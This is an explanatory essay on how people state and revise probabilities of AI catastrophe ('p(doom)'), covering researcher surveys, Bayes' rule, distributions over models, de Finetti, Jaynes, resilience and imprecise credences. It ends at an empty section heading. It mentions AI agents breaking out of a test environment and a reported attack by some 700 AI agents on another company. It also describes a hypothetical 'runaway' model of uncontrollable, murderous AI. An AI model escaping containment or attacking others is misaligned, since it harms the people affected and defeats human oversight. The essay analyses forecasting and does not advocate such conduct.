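# Single probabilities and probability distributions for catastrophic claims that are hard to test

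## What is someone reporting when they give a probability of AI catastrophe?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers, executives and journalists share these figures in interviews and on social media, usually as one number, and they tend to raise or lower it by feel when news arrives. A more laborious method is to write down rival accounts of how AI might develop, give each a weight, work out how likely each one makes a catastrophe, and revise the weights with Bayes' rule, a theorem in probability theory about how evidence should change belief. Even if both methods give 10% on a given day, they can give different figures a month later.

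Someone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is reporting a credence, which is their degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers often explain credence through a choice between gambles. Suppose someone can win a prize either if it rains tomorrow or if they draw the one red ball from an urn of ten. If they have no preference between the two gambles, their credence in rain is 0.1. That figure depends partly on the person's information, so two people can hold different credences without either having made a mistake. This comparison doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize, so listeners have to take the figure on trust.

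A point probability is a single number given as the probability of an outcome, without an explanation of its basis. A weather service with decades of records and a person who is guessing can both say 10%. Most p(doom) figures that the public sees are point probabilities.

The term "p(doom)" dates back to at least 2010, when Tim Tyler, a commenter on an internet forum, wrote "p(DOOM)" in a remark that an organisation warning of doom had a financial reason to exaggerate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in an online discussion in late 2021, and it spread widely after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord with estimates for the coming century, may have encouraged people to put numbers on the risk. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"* recalls, without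 much certainty, that readers adopted Ord's framing and supplied their own figures. The same discussion includes the complaint that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show membership among people who worry about AI. Where that is true, the number someone states in public may differ from their credence.

### Bayes' rule and revision by feel

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule then reads:

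posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, and that the test comes back positive for 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy. A positive result is then ten times more probable in an ill person than in a healthy one, a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 9,900 are healthy and 891 of them test positive, so 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill.

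The clinic can count patients to get the prior and the likelihood ratio, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. Most people who revise a p(doom) rely on informal updating, which means they move a point probability up or down by judgement, without stating hypotheses or likelihoods. For example, someone reads that AI agents broke out of a test environment, feels that things are worse than they had thought, and goes from 10% to 20%. Their odds have moved from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which is consistent with Bayes' rule only if the news was 2.25 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The person has probably never considered that claim about the world.

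Public revisions are often vaguer than this. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The word "now" suggests a change, but "meaningful" could cover 2% or 40%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has revised his view of the timing. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that he and others had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years. Expecting AI sooner could well raise someone's probability of catastrophe, but how much depends on what they think the extra decades would have achieved.

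According to International Business Times, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, agreed in a September 2026 BBC interview that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

### What AI researchers answer

The best-known survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports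 that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

Each respondent gave one number, so the range shows how much respondents disagreed, not how uncertain any of them was. The same answer of 5% could come from a researcher who felt fairly sure that the risk was about one in twenty or from one who wavered between almost nothing and a third.

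AI Impacts published the successor survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

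The doubling of the median overstates the change. People answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few answers change, and the mean rose by only about two points. The two rounds also drew separate samples, so the difference doesn't show that any one person revised their estimate. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team drew its addresses.

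Critics have also attacked the wording of the 2023 survey question, including in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the journal version of the survey, Grace et al. report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The share therefore varied noticeably with the wording but remained substantial under every version. This comparison cannot show whether merely asking about extinction puts the idea in people's heads, because every version asked about an outcome of that kind.

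Ten per cent is now a common answer. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what people have written. Agreement of this kind adds little evidence about the risk.

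The experiment does show how much a single number can leave out. Kauk also asked each model for a 90% interval around its estimate. At the highest reasoning settings, the upper end of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher than at medium reasoning, while the central estimate hardly changed.

### One name, several events

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view and that he called the risk from present models low. The body of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the estimate correctly, but the summary above the article gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. This error makes the claim much more alarming, because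 it puts the same probability on about four years instead of ten.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ in the time period they cover, among other things. According to *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone. A commenter on that post points out that someone who expects today's language models to stall and real general intelligence to be hard to control can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

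Definitions of AI catastrophe also differ in severity. Some include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and a person's probability for "extinction or disempowerment" should be at least as high as their probability for extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies with experts and experienced forecasters, has asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, counts outcomes such as a million deaths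 or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

Some figures also take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. In a 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, the median researcher gave 2% to human extinction as the long-run result of high-level machine intelligence. A question of that form leaves out the chance that such machines never come. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker systems, the full probability is a product:

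P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

Two people can both report a 10% probability of AI catastrophe but hold different beliefs. One may think advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. The other may put those chances at 95% and about 10.5%. If a breakthrough made advanced AI certain, the first person's probability of catastrophe would rise to 20% and the second's to about 10.5%.

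The assumption about what people will do in response matters at least as much. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 5% if governments regulate AI strictly and 40% if they do not. If one thinks strict regulation is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, they should report 8.5% and 33% respectively. Their answers differ only because they disagree about how likely regulation is. Questions seldom specify which assumption to make, but the organisers of a public debate at Harvard University did so by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives both that addition and the fact that people had chosen to attend as possible reasons why the audience's average was so much higher than the researchers'.

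The following figures show the result.

| Whose figure | Event | By when | Stated assumption | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard audience before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | "Unimpeded" | Mean 50.5% |
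| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within a decade | None | Above 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |

Even when people are estimating the probability of the same event, their answers can take different forms. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Nanda's figure is a lower bound, so it does not contradict Irving's, and Hubinger's does not contradict Irving's either.

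### Why the claim is hard to test

A careful questioner can resolve differences in definition by naming the event, the date and the assumptions, but nobody can check the answer in the usual way. A claim is hard to test when its outcome comes late, comes at most once, or leaves nobody to score the forecast, and human extinction by 2100 has all three features. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days soon finds out whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can make such a count for extinction.

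Scientists can estimate the probability of extinction by asteroid from data, even though, as with extinction by AI, nobody would be left to check the forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains how. Scientists use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They use physics to estimate the energy at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe, and the frequency at that energy gives the risk. For example, if one such impact occurred every million years on average, the chance in any century would be about 1 in 10,000. Further observation can correct each part of this calculation, even if the catastrophe never occurs.

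An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class, and the choice of class might change the estimate by about a fifth. No comparable method exists for AI catastrophe. People have looked for a reference class in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. The essay rejects them all, arguing that none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It concedes that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that forecasters have had some success with political events that looked unprecedented at the time. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions) disagree by roughly a factor of ten, which is at least consistent with the lack of a settled method.

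The essay's sharpest criticism is that giving a subjective probability merely lets forecasters avoid explaining it. That is fair to someone who gives only a figure such as 10%, but less fair to someone who also sets out the accounts they are weighing and the probability each implies, since a critic can then dispute the parts. Physicists can use small asteroid impacts to estimate the probability of large ones because they have a curve that connects the two. AI incidents don't come with such a curve. In July 2026, for example, some 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania. Anyone who wants to get from an incident like that to a probability of extinction has to supply the curve themselves, and several quite different ones would fit.

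## What can a distribution over a probability mean for an event that happens at most once?

Someone who finds several such curves plausible can give each one a weight instead of picking one. The result is a distribution over a probability, meaning weights spread over the possible values of an unknown chance, or over models that each imply a different probability. A coin is the clearest example of what such a distribution adds to a single number, because anyone can flip it again. Human extinction can happen only once, so some of what is true of the coin needs a separate argument for extinction.

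### A coin of unknown bias

*[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses the example of a possibly weighted coin whose chance of landing heads, θ, is unknown. Someone with no idea of the weighting might start with a uniform prior, under which every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The coin then lands heads three times in a row.

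To take account of the three heads, they apply Bayes' rule to every value of θ. A coin with chance θ gives three heads with probability θ³. That is 72.9% if θ is 0.9 and 12.5% if θ is 0.5, so 0.9 is now almost six times as plausible as 0.5. Once they rescale the weights to add up to 1, the curve is 4θ³, which statisticians call the Beta(4,1) distribution. The probability of a fourth head is the average value of θ under this curve:

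P(heads next) = ∫₀¹ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5 = 0.8

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the same answer. As Zabell (1989) states it in *The Rule of Succession*, if an event has occurred m times in succession, the probability that it will occur again is (m + 1)/(m + 2). He also records the ridicule the rule drew from John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others. One reason for caution is that with m = 0, the rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to any event that has never had a trial. That may be reasonable for an unfamiliar coin, but few people would accept it for extinction.

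For a single bet on the next flip, only the 80% matters. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 80 cents both to this person and to someone who has tested the coin for years and knows that θ is 0.8.

The rest of the distribution starts to matter with a second flip. Before the first flip, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 1/2, the same as for a fair coin. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4 with a fair coin, but ∫₀¹ θ² dθ = 1/3 under the uniform prior. They differ because, under the uniform prior, a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. It raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

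A short formula covers every case of this kind:

credence in heads after one head = mean + variance/mean

The variance measures how widely the weights spread around their mean. For the uniform prior, the variance is 1/12, so the credence rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin known to be fair, the variance is zero, so the credence does not change.

titotal uses the coin to criticise what the post calls "pop-Bayes", in which people guess a prior and a likelihood ratio and multiply. Starting from 50%, how would anyone guess the likelihood ratio for a head? Correct ratios do exist. They are 2 for the first head, 3/2 for the second and 4/3 for the third, which take the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1. But they come from the distribution. Someone who wrote down "80%" after the third flip and forgot the rest could not work out that the next head deserves a ratio of 5/4, or that it would deserve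 a ratio of 1 if they already knew the coin's bias.

### Weights on models of AI

titotal applies this to AI catastrophe by replacing the possible values of θ with models of the world. An imaginary woman, Harriet, cannot decide between three models, which titotal admits are simplified. In the runaway model, intelligence can increase without limit and leads to murderous AI that nobody can stop, so the probability of catastrophe is close to 100%. In the warning-shot model, progress is slow enough for smaller accidents to prompt restrictions, and the probability is about 1%. In the hype model, today's systems don't lead to real general intelligence, which is a century away. Catastrophe would then require something absurd, such as connecting a chatbot to the nuclear launch codes, and the probability is about one in a trillion.

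Harriet's model weights are the credences she gives to these rival accounts: 5%, 70% and 25%. Her probability of catastrophe is the weighted average.

0.05 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.000000000001 ≈ 0.057

So Harriet's p(doom) is 5.7%, and 5 of those 5.7 points come from a model that she thinks is 95% likely to be wrong. If she had to make one bet today, she would bet the same way as someone who had simply guessed 5.7%. But Harriet has also committed herself to claims about the world, such as whether accidents would prompt restrictions. She can also divide the models further. The post describes three versions of the warning-shot model, with low, medium and high security around biological and nuclear weapons. If she read an article about poor security, she would shift weight between those three versions and barely change the weights of the other two models.

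The two-heads result has a counterpart for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because such a catastrophe may have many opportunities to happen. Suppose developers will release 100 very powerful systems, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose there is a 90% probability that the developers' safety methods work perfectly on every system, and a 10% probability that they leave each system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance per system is still 1%, but the overall risk is only about 10%, because either all the systems are dangerous or none are. Anyone who starts from a risk per system or per year therefore needs to know how the uncertainty is distributed, even to calculate a single probability for the century.

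The shape of a distribution over models depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, so Harriet could describe the same beliefs with distributions of different shapes.

| How Harriet divides the possibilities | Weights | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 5% on nearly 100%, 70% on 1%, 25% on nearly 0% | 1% | 5.7% |
| Runaway model or anything else | 5% on nearly 100%, 95% on 0.74% | 0.74% | 5.7% |
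| No division | All on 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Catastrophe happens or does not | 5.7% on 100%, 94.3% on 0% | 0% | 5.7% |

The mean is the same in every row, but the median ranges from 0% to 5.7%, even though Harriet's beliefs have not changed. A commenter on the post rejects talk of a "median P(doom)" for this reason. The commenter also advises against the phrase "probability of a probability", and prefers that people assign probabilities to scenarios and then give the probability of catastrophe in each. Harriet can do that without saying anything mysterious. But a drawing of her distribution without the models would tell readers little about the risk.

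### Four things people call "the distribution"

A remark such as "my p(doom) is somewhere between 1% and 30%" could describe the weights the speaker gives to possible values of a chance or to different models. It could also be a prediction of the speaker's future opinion or a summary of what other people think.

| What the weights are spread over | Example | Must the mean equal the person's credence? |
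|---|---|---|
| A chance | "Each new system has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of escaping control" | Yes, if the chance is that of the event in question |
| Models | "5% on runaway AI, 70% on warning shots, 25% on hype" | Yes |
| One's own later credence | "Next year I will probably say 3%, but I might say 30%" | Yes, for a consistent Bayesian |
| Other people's opinions | "Researchers' answers run from 0% to 70%" | No |

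A distribution over a chance makes most sense where a process repeats, as asteroid impacts do. It is much less clear whether the whole future of AI has a chance. If present facts already settle the outcome, the chance is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Harriet can avoid this question because the 1% in her warning-shot model is only the credence she would have if she knew the model was right.

Two people can have the same distribution over an event's chance but very different distributions over their own later credence, because they expect to learn different things. Suppose a die is equally likely to be an ordinary one, which rolls a six one time in six, or a loaded one, which does so half the time. The probability of a six is then 1/3. Someone about to watch a hundred rolls of the die can expect their credence to end up near 1/6 or near 1/2, with equal probability, while someone who will see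 no rolls will still say 1/3 tomorrow.

A person's present credence also limits how likely they can consistently think a large change in it is. Someone whose credence is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 10% by the end of the year. That possibility alone would make their expected future credence at least 1%, ten times their present credence, and the two should be equal.

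The range of answers in a survey shows only how far the respondents disagree. Harriet could treat each researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey as a model and weight them all equally, which would make her own credence the survey mean of 16.2%. But she would be assuming that every researcher is equally likely to be right, which nothing in the survey shows.

### Savage's objection

The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded much of the modern theory of personal probability, thought it meaningful to assign probabilities to one-off events, such as calling it very improbable that France would become a monarchy within a decade. He also accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. He saw the temptation to express this with a second layer of probabilities about the first, but thought it could not work, for two reasons.

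If a person has probabilities for the possible values of a probability, they can use them to average those values, as Harriet does to get 5.7%. The average can be used wherever the original single number was, so anyone who added the second layer because they distrusted single numbers is back with a single number. Savage credited this point to Max Woodbury. Savage's other reason against adding a second layer was that it leads to a third. If Harriet is unsure whether the runaway model has a probability of 5%, she should presumably also be unsure of her weights, then of her weights on those weights, and so on without end.

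Savage was right that the distribution can be reduced to its average, at least for one bet made now. But a person can also use the distribution to work out how to respond to what happens next. Two people can both give a coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads and still disagree about the probability of two heads in a row, which is an ordinary event they could bet on.

Harriet can stop the regress at the models, because any further layer averages out to a single set of model weights. Suppose she is torn between her original weights and a second set of 15%, 60% and 25%, and gives each set a probability of one half. The averaged weights are 10%, 65% and 25%, which give a probability of catastrophe of 10.65%. She has a reason to add a layer only if it refers to something she could find out about, such as which of two research teams measured a quantity correctly, and the new layer is then part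 of a more detailed model.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a different defense of second-order probabilities. A person's beliefs are facts about that person, and people can be uncertain about facts about themselves. A person can therefore have a credence about what their own credence is, without having to form a further credence about that one. This argument supports second-order probabilities for someone who isn't sure what they themselves believe, but Harriet's weights describe her uncertainty about AI.

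### De Finetti's way of removing the unknown chance

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that there are any unknown probabilities. In his view, a probability is somebody's opinion, not a hidden quantity that further research could uncover. Although this seems to rule out a coin of unknown bias, he found a way to keep the calculation without the hidden quantity.

He began with a person's credences about sequences of flips. The person treats the flips as exchangeable if the order makes no difference to them, so that heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if someone takes this attitude to a sequence that could go on for ever, their credences must have a particular form. For any given sequence of n flips with k heads:

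P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here F works exactly like a prior distribution over the coin's bias. The person doesn't have to believe that such a bias exists, because F follows from their opinions about flips. Savage, who rejected second-order probabilities, found this account of the coin satisfactory.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2. The order therefore makes no difference, but no distribution F fits, because F would have to put all its weight on θ = 0 to give red-red a probability of zero and all its weight on θ = 1 to do the same for black-black.

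For an event that happens at most once, the theorem determines even less about F. When n is 1, the formula requires only that the mean of F equal the person's credence. If someone's credence in extinction is 10%, F could put all its weight on 10%, or 90% of its weight on 0 and 10% on 1, or be any other distribution with that mean. The person's credence in extinction therefore gives no content to a distribution over the chance of extinction. That content has to come from their opinions about other events that would be more probable in one model than in another. Harriet's weights meet this requirement as long as her models differ about something observable other than the final outcome, such as whether AI systems keep improving.

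### Jaynes's A_p distribution

E. T. Jaynes, an American physicist, wanted to attach a distribution over a probability to a single claim that isn't part of a sequence. He argues in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency. He calls confusing such inferences with physical tendencies the "mind projection fallacy". On this view, we can give a catastrophe a probability even if it could happen only once.

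Jaynes added a distribution partly for a practical reason. *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, imagines a robot that reasons by the rules of probability and must search its entire memory for each new problem. Human brains seem to store conclusions and forget the details behind them. Jaynes wanted the robot to be able to do the same, but a single probability doesn't record how much new evidence should change it. He would give a probability of 1/2 both to heads on a penny he had inspected carefully and to the claim that there was once life on Mars. One good fossil would change his mind about Mars, whereas he would barely revise his estimate for the penny after another flip.

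For a claim A, such as "there was once life on Mars", he therefore defined a family of further propositions, one for every number p from 0 to 1. The proposition A_p means, roughly, that the probability of A is p regardless of what else one has learned. In symbols, where E stands for any other evidence:

P(A | A_p, E) = p

The robot stores a density over these propositions, and its probability for A is the mean of that density. The density for the penny has a narrow peak at 1/2, so new evidence hardly moves the mean.

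Readers disagree about what A_p is. The blog post *Ap distribution* (2024) describes the distribution as a probability about a probability. It treats A_p as shorthand for an unlimited supply of evidence that leaves a person at p, so the distribution is a forecast of where their credence will finally settle. The post compares a coin known to be fair with a trick coin known to have either two heads or two tails. For the fair coin all the weight is at 1/2, and for the trick coin half is at 0 and half at 1. Both distributions give heads a probability of 1/2, but a single flip of the trick coin shows whether it has two heads or two tails.

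A sceptical reader can reply that nothing here is new, because statistics textbooks already use an unknown parameter θ, and "θ = p" plays the same role as A_p. Others think Jaynes went further by extending the method from repeated trials to any claim. They see the density as a summary of the evidence so far, which does not require an infinite supply of evidence. Jaynes himself declined to call the density a real probability, and described it as a number that obeys the rules of probability theory.

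This disagreement matters more for Mars than for the coin. Either there was life on Mars or there wasn't, so unlimited evidence would bring everyone's credence close to 0 or 1. If the distribution is a forecast of final credence, it must look like the one for the trick coin, with half its weight at each end. A compressed record of present evidence could have some other shape. Under either reading, the definition must also restrict what E can include, because if E includes the discovery that A is true, the probability of A is 1, whatever p was.

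Extinction creates a further problem for the forecast of final credence. Anyone alive in 2101 will give "humans went extinct by 2100" a probability of 0. A person who wants to forecast their later credence therefore has to choose an earlier date and a limited amount of learning, such as another year of study. A commenter on titotal's post suggests something close to this, the probability one would give after learning and thinking much more, but without becoming omniscient. The commenter concedes that the definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify how much more.

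Jaynes and de Finetti would give different advice about a one-off claim. Jaynes allows a distribution for a single claim but leaves its meaning open, while de Finetti's theorem supplies one only to someone with opinions about a long sequence. Neither treated probability as a physical property, and Jaynes's chapter ends with de Finetti's theorem, but Jaynes (1995) reports in *Probability Theory* that little more than a loose philosophical agreement was left between them. He objected strongly to de Finetti's handling of infinite sets.

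### Resilience

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in the nineteenth century that to express a state of belief, "not one number but two are requisite". The first was the probability, and the second depended on how much knowledge the probability was based on. Philosophers now often describe the effect of that knowledge as resilience, which is how little a credence would change in response to further evidence or thought.

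Over a long run of coin flips, knowledge can increase while the probability stays the same. Under the uniform prior, the credence in heads is 1/2, and one head raises it to 2/3. After five heads and five tails the credence is 1/2 again, but another head now raises it only to 7/13, or about 54%. After 500 of each, another head raises it to about 50.05%. The philosopher James Joyce uses this kind of contrast to separate the balance of the evidence from its weight. The credence itself reflects the balance, while the weight tends to show in how closely the person's beliefs about the underlying chance cluster around one value, and therefore in how stable the credence is.

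Skyrms defined the resilience of a credence as 1 minus the largest amount the credence would move if the person learned any combination of facts from a given list. A resilience of 1 means that none of those facts would change the credence.

Harriet's resilience depends on the list of things she might learn. If she could learn which of the three models is right, her credence could jump from 5.7% to nearly 100%, so her resilience is only about 0.06. But suppose she could learn only whether the hype model is right. If it is, her credence falls to almost 0. If it isn't, she divides 5.7% by the remaining 75% and gets 7.6%. The larger change is 5.7 percentage points, so her resilience is about 0.94. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, so a critic who calls her estimate fragile needs to say what she might learn.

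A low-resilience estimate can still be the best available one. People sometimes object that the evidence on AI catastrophe is too thin for anyone to put a number on it. If they mean that a few months of research could change the number a great deal, they may be right, but the same is true of the 1/3 for the die before anyone has rolled it. An estimate can also be resilient for a bad reason. If no evidence that separates Harriet's models will arrive before the catastrophe, she will keep saying 5.7% for years without having learned anything.

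### Sets of probabilities

All of this assumes that Harriet can choose her weights, but she may feel that nothing in her evidence favours giving the runaway model 5% rather than 3% or 12%. In that case she could give a set of probabilities, which is a range of admissible credences with no weights attached to them. Philosophers also call this an imprecise credence.

Suppose she will say only that the runaway model's weight lies between 1% and 20%, and she divides the remainder between the other two models in the old ratio of 70 to 25. Her probability of catastrophe then ranges from about 1.7% to about 20.6%. This range is not a distribution and has no mean, because she won't say whether any part of it is more plausible than another.

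The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, thought that even the most careful reasoning could not be expected to identify a most probable hypothesis from little or no information. Others arrived at ranges by considering how to measure belief. In *The Measurement of Belief*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes questions whether the usual axioms, which imply exact probabilities, describe pure rationality. He offers a system in which measurement gives each event an upper and a lower probability. Similarly, if a parcel is heavier than three standard weights and lighter than four, weighing it against them gives only a range, and thinking more about the parcel won't narrow that range.

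Joyce compares a set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has exact credences and updates them by Bayes' rule. The person whose beliefs the committee represents has a definite opinion only where all the members agree.

Comparisons between gambles provide some support for sets of probabilities. Someone may be unable to choose between winning a prize if a certain hard-to-test claim is true and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls out of 100. If their credence in the claim is exactly 10%, they should prefer the urn once an eleventh red ball replaces one of the others, yet many people would still be unable to decide. A defender of exact credences can answer that the person has an exact credence near 10% but can't identify it by introspection. The hesitation alone doesn't show which account is right.

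Learning from evidence is difficult with a set of probabilities. Walley's method for coins starts with a set of priors that together allow any probability of heads from 0% to 100%, but gives each prior only as much weight as a fixed number of imaginary flips. If that number is two, three heads in a row narrow the range to between 60% and 100%, and 80 heads in 100 flips narrow it to between 78.4% and 80.4%. Without the fixed number, the set would include priors so strong that even three million heads would hardly change them, and the range would stay at 0% to 100%. Extinction provides no repeated trials, so a person who starts with the full range and updates only on observed extinctions will keep it. To start with a narrower range, they have to use judgement, as they would in choosing a single prior.

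Evidence can even widen the range. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone has no idea whether a claim is true, and their credence covers everything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up. The claim is therefore true exactly if the coin landed heads, so the two must have the same probability. Under Bayes' rule, the person's credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, even though the coin is fair. White took this as a reason to reject sets of probabilities. Joyce accepts the result, arguing that what the person saw ties the coin to a claim they know nothing about.

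### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2010 that rational credences must be exact. He imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence hardly seems to support any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, but Elga thought that refusing to have one leads to bad decisions.

His argument uses two bets on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone knows they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about H in between. They care only about money and value each extra dollar equally. Accepting both bets gains them $5 whether or not H is true, so it would be foolish to turn both down.

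With an exact credence p in H, the expected values are:

Bet A: 15 − 25p dollars
Bet B: 25p − 10 dollars

Bet A is favourable if p is below 60%, and bet B is favourable if p is above 40%. Every number satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a person with an exact credence will always want at least one of the bets. For someone whose set runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A could be anything from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Most decision rules for sets would let them refuse either bet offered by itself. They could then refuse A and then B, and so forgo a certain $5, without breaking any rule. The same problem arises at different stakes for narrower ranges, including Harriet's 1.7% to 20.6%.

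One reply is to judge the two choices together and forbid refusing both bets. Elga objected that this makes the second decision depend unreasonably on the past. Suppose one person has just refused bet A and another was never offered it. Both are now offered bet B, and they have the same evidence and the same money. It would be odd if only the second person were free to refuse.

A person who plans ahead can meet this objection. Suppose they always choose the option with the best worst case across their set. They can foresee that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B, because B by itself has a possible expected loss of $7.50, and they will end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two bets together pay a certain $5. So they accept A. Their second decision does depend on the first, but for the ordinary reason that someone who already holds A can use B to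 remove the risk. This reply works for people who know that both offers are coming, as Elga's example specifies, but in many real decisions people don't know what they will be offered next.

The philosopher Susanna Rinard instead treats a set of credences as a case of indeterminacy, where an action is definitely wrong only if every credence in the set rules it out. Every credence in the set recommends at least one of Elga's bets, so refusing both is definitely wrong, though it may be indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. The philosopher Sarah Moss is more willing to let someone refuse both. She compares that person to someone in a moral dilemma who acts on one reasonable view in the morning and has changed their mind by the afternoon. Each decision can be rational when they make it, even though the two together cost them $5.

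Others accept that decisions need an exact number and keep the set as a description of the evidence. Harriet could then report a range of 1.7% to 20.6% and pick 5.7% when she has to act. But the range would no longer affect what she does. If a safety measure is worth its price only when the risk of catastrophe is above 5%, Harriet should narrowly support it at 5.7% and oppose it at 4%. Both figures are well inside her range, and by her own account she had no reason, based on the evidence, to choose one over the other.

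## How do the two methods differ when new evidence arrives?

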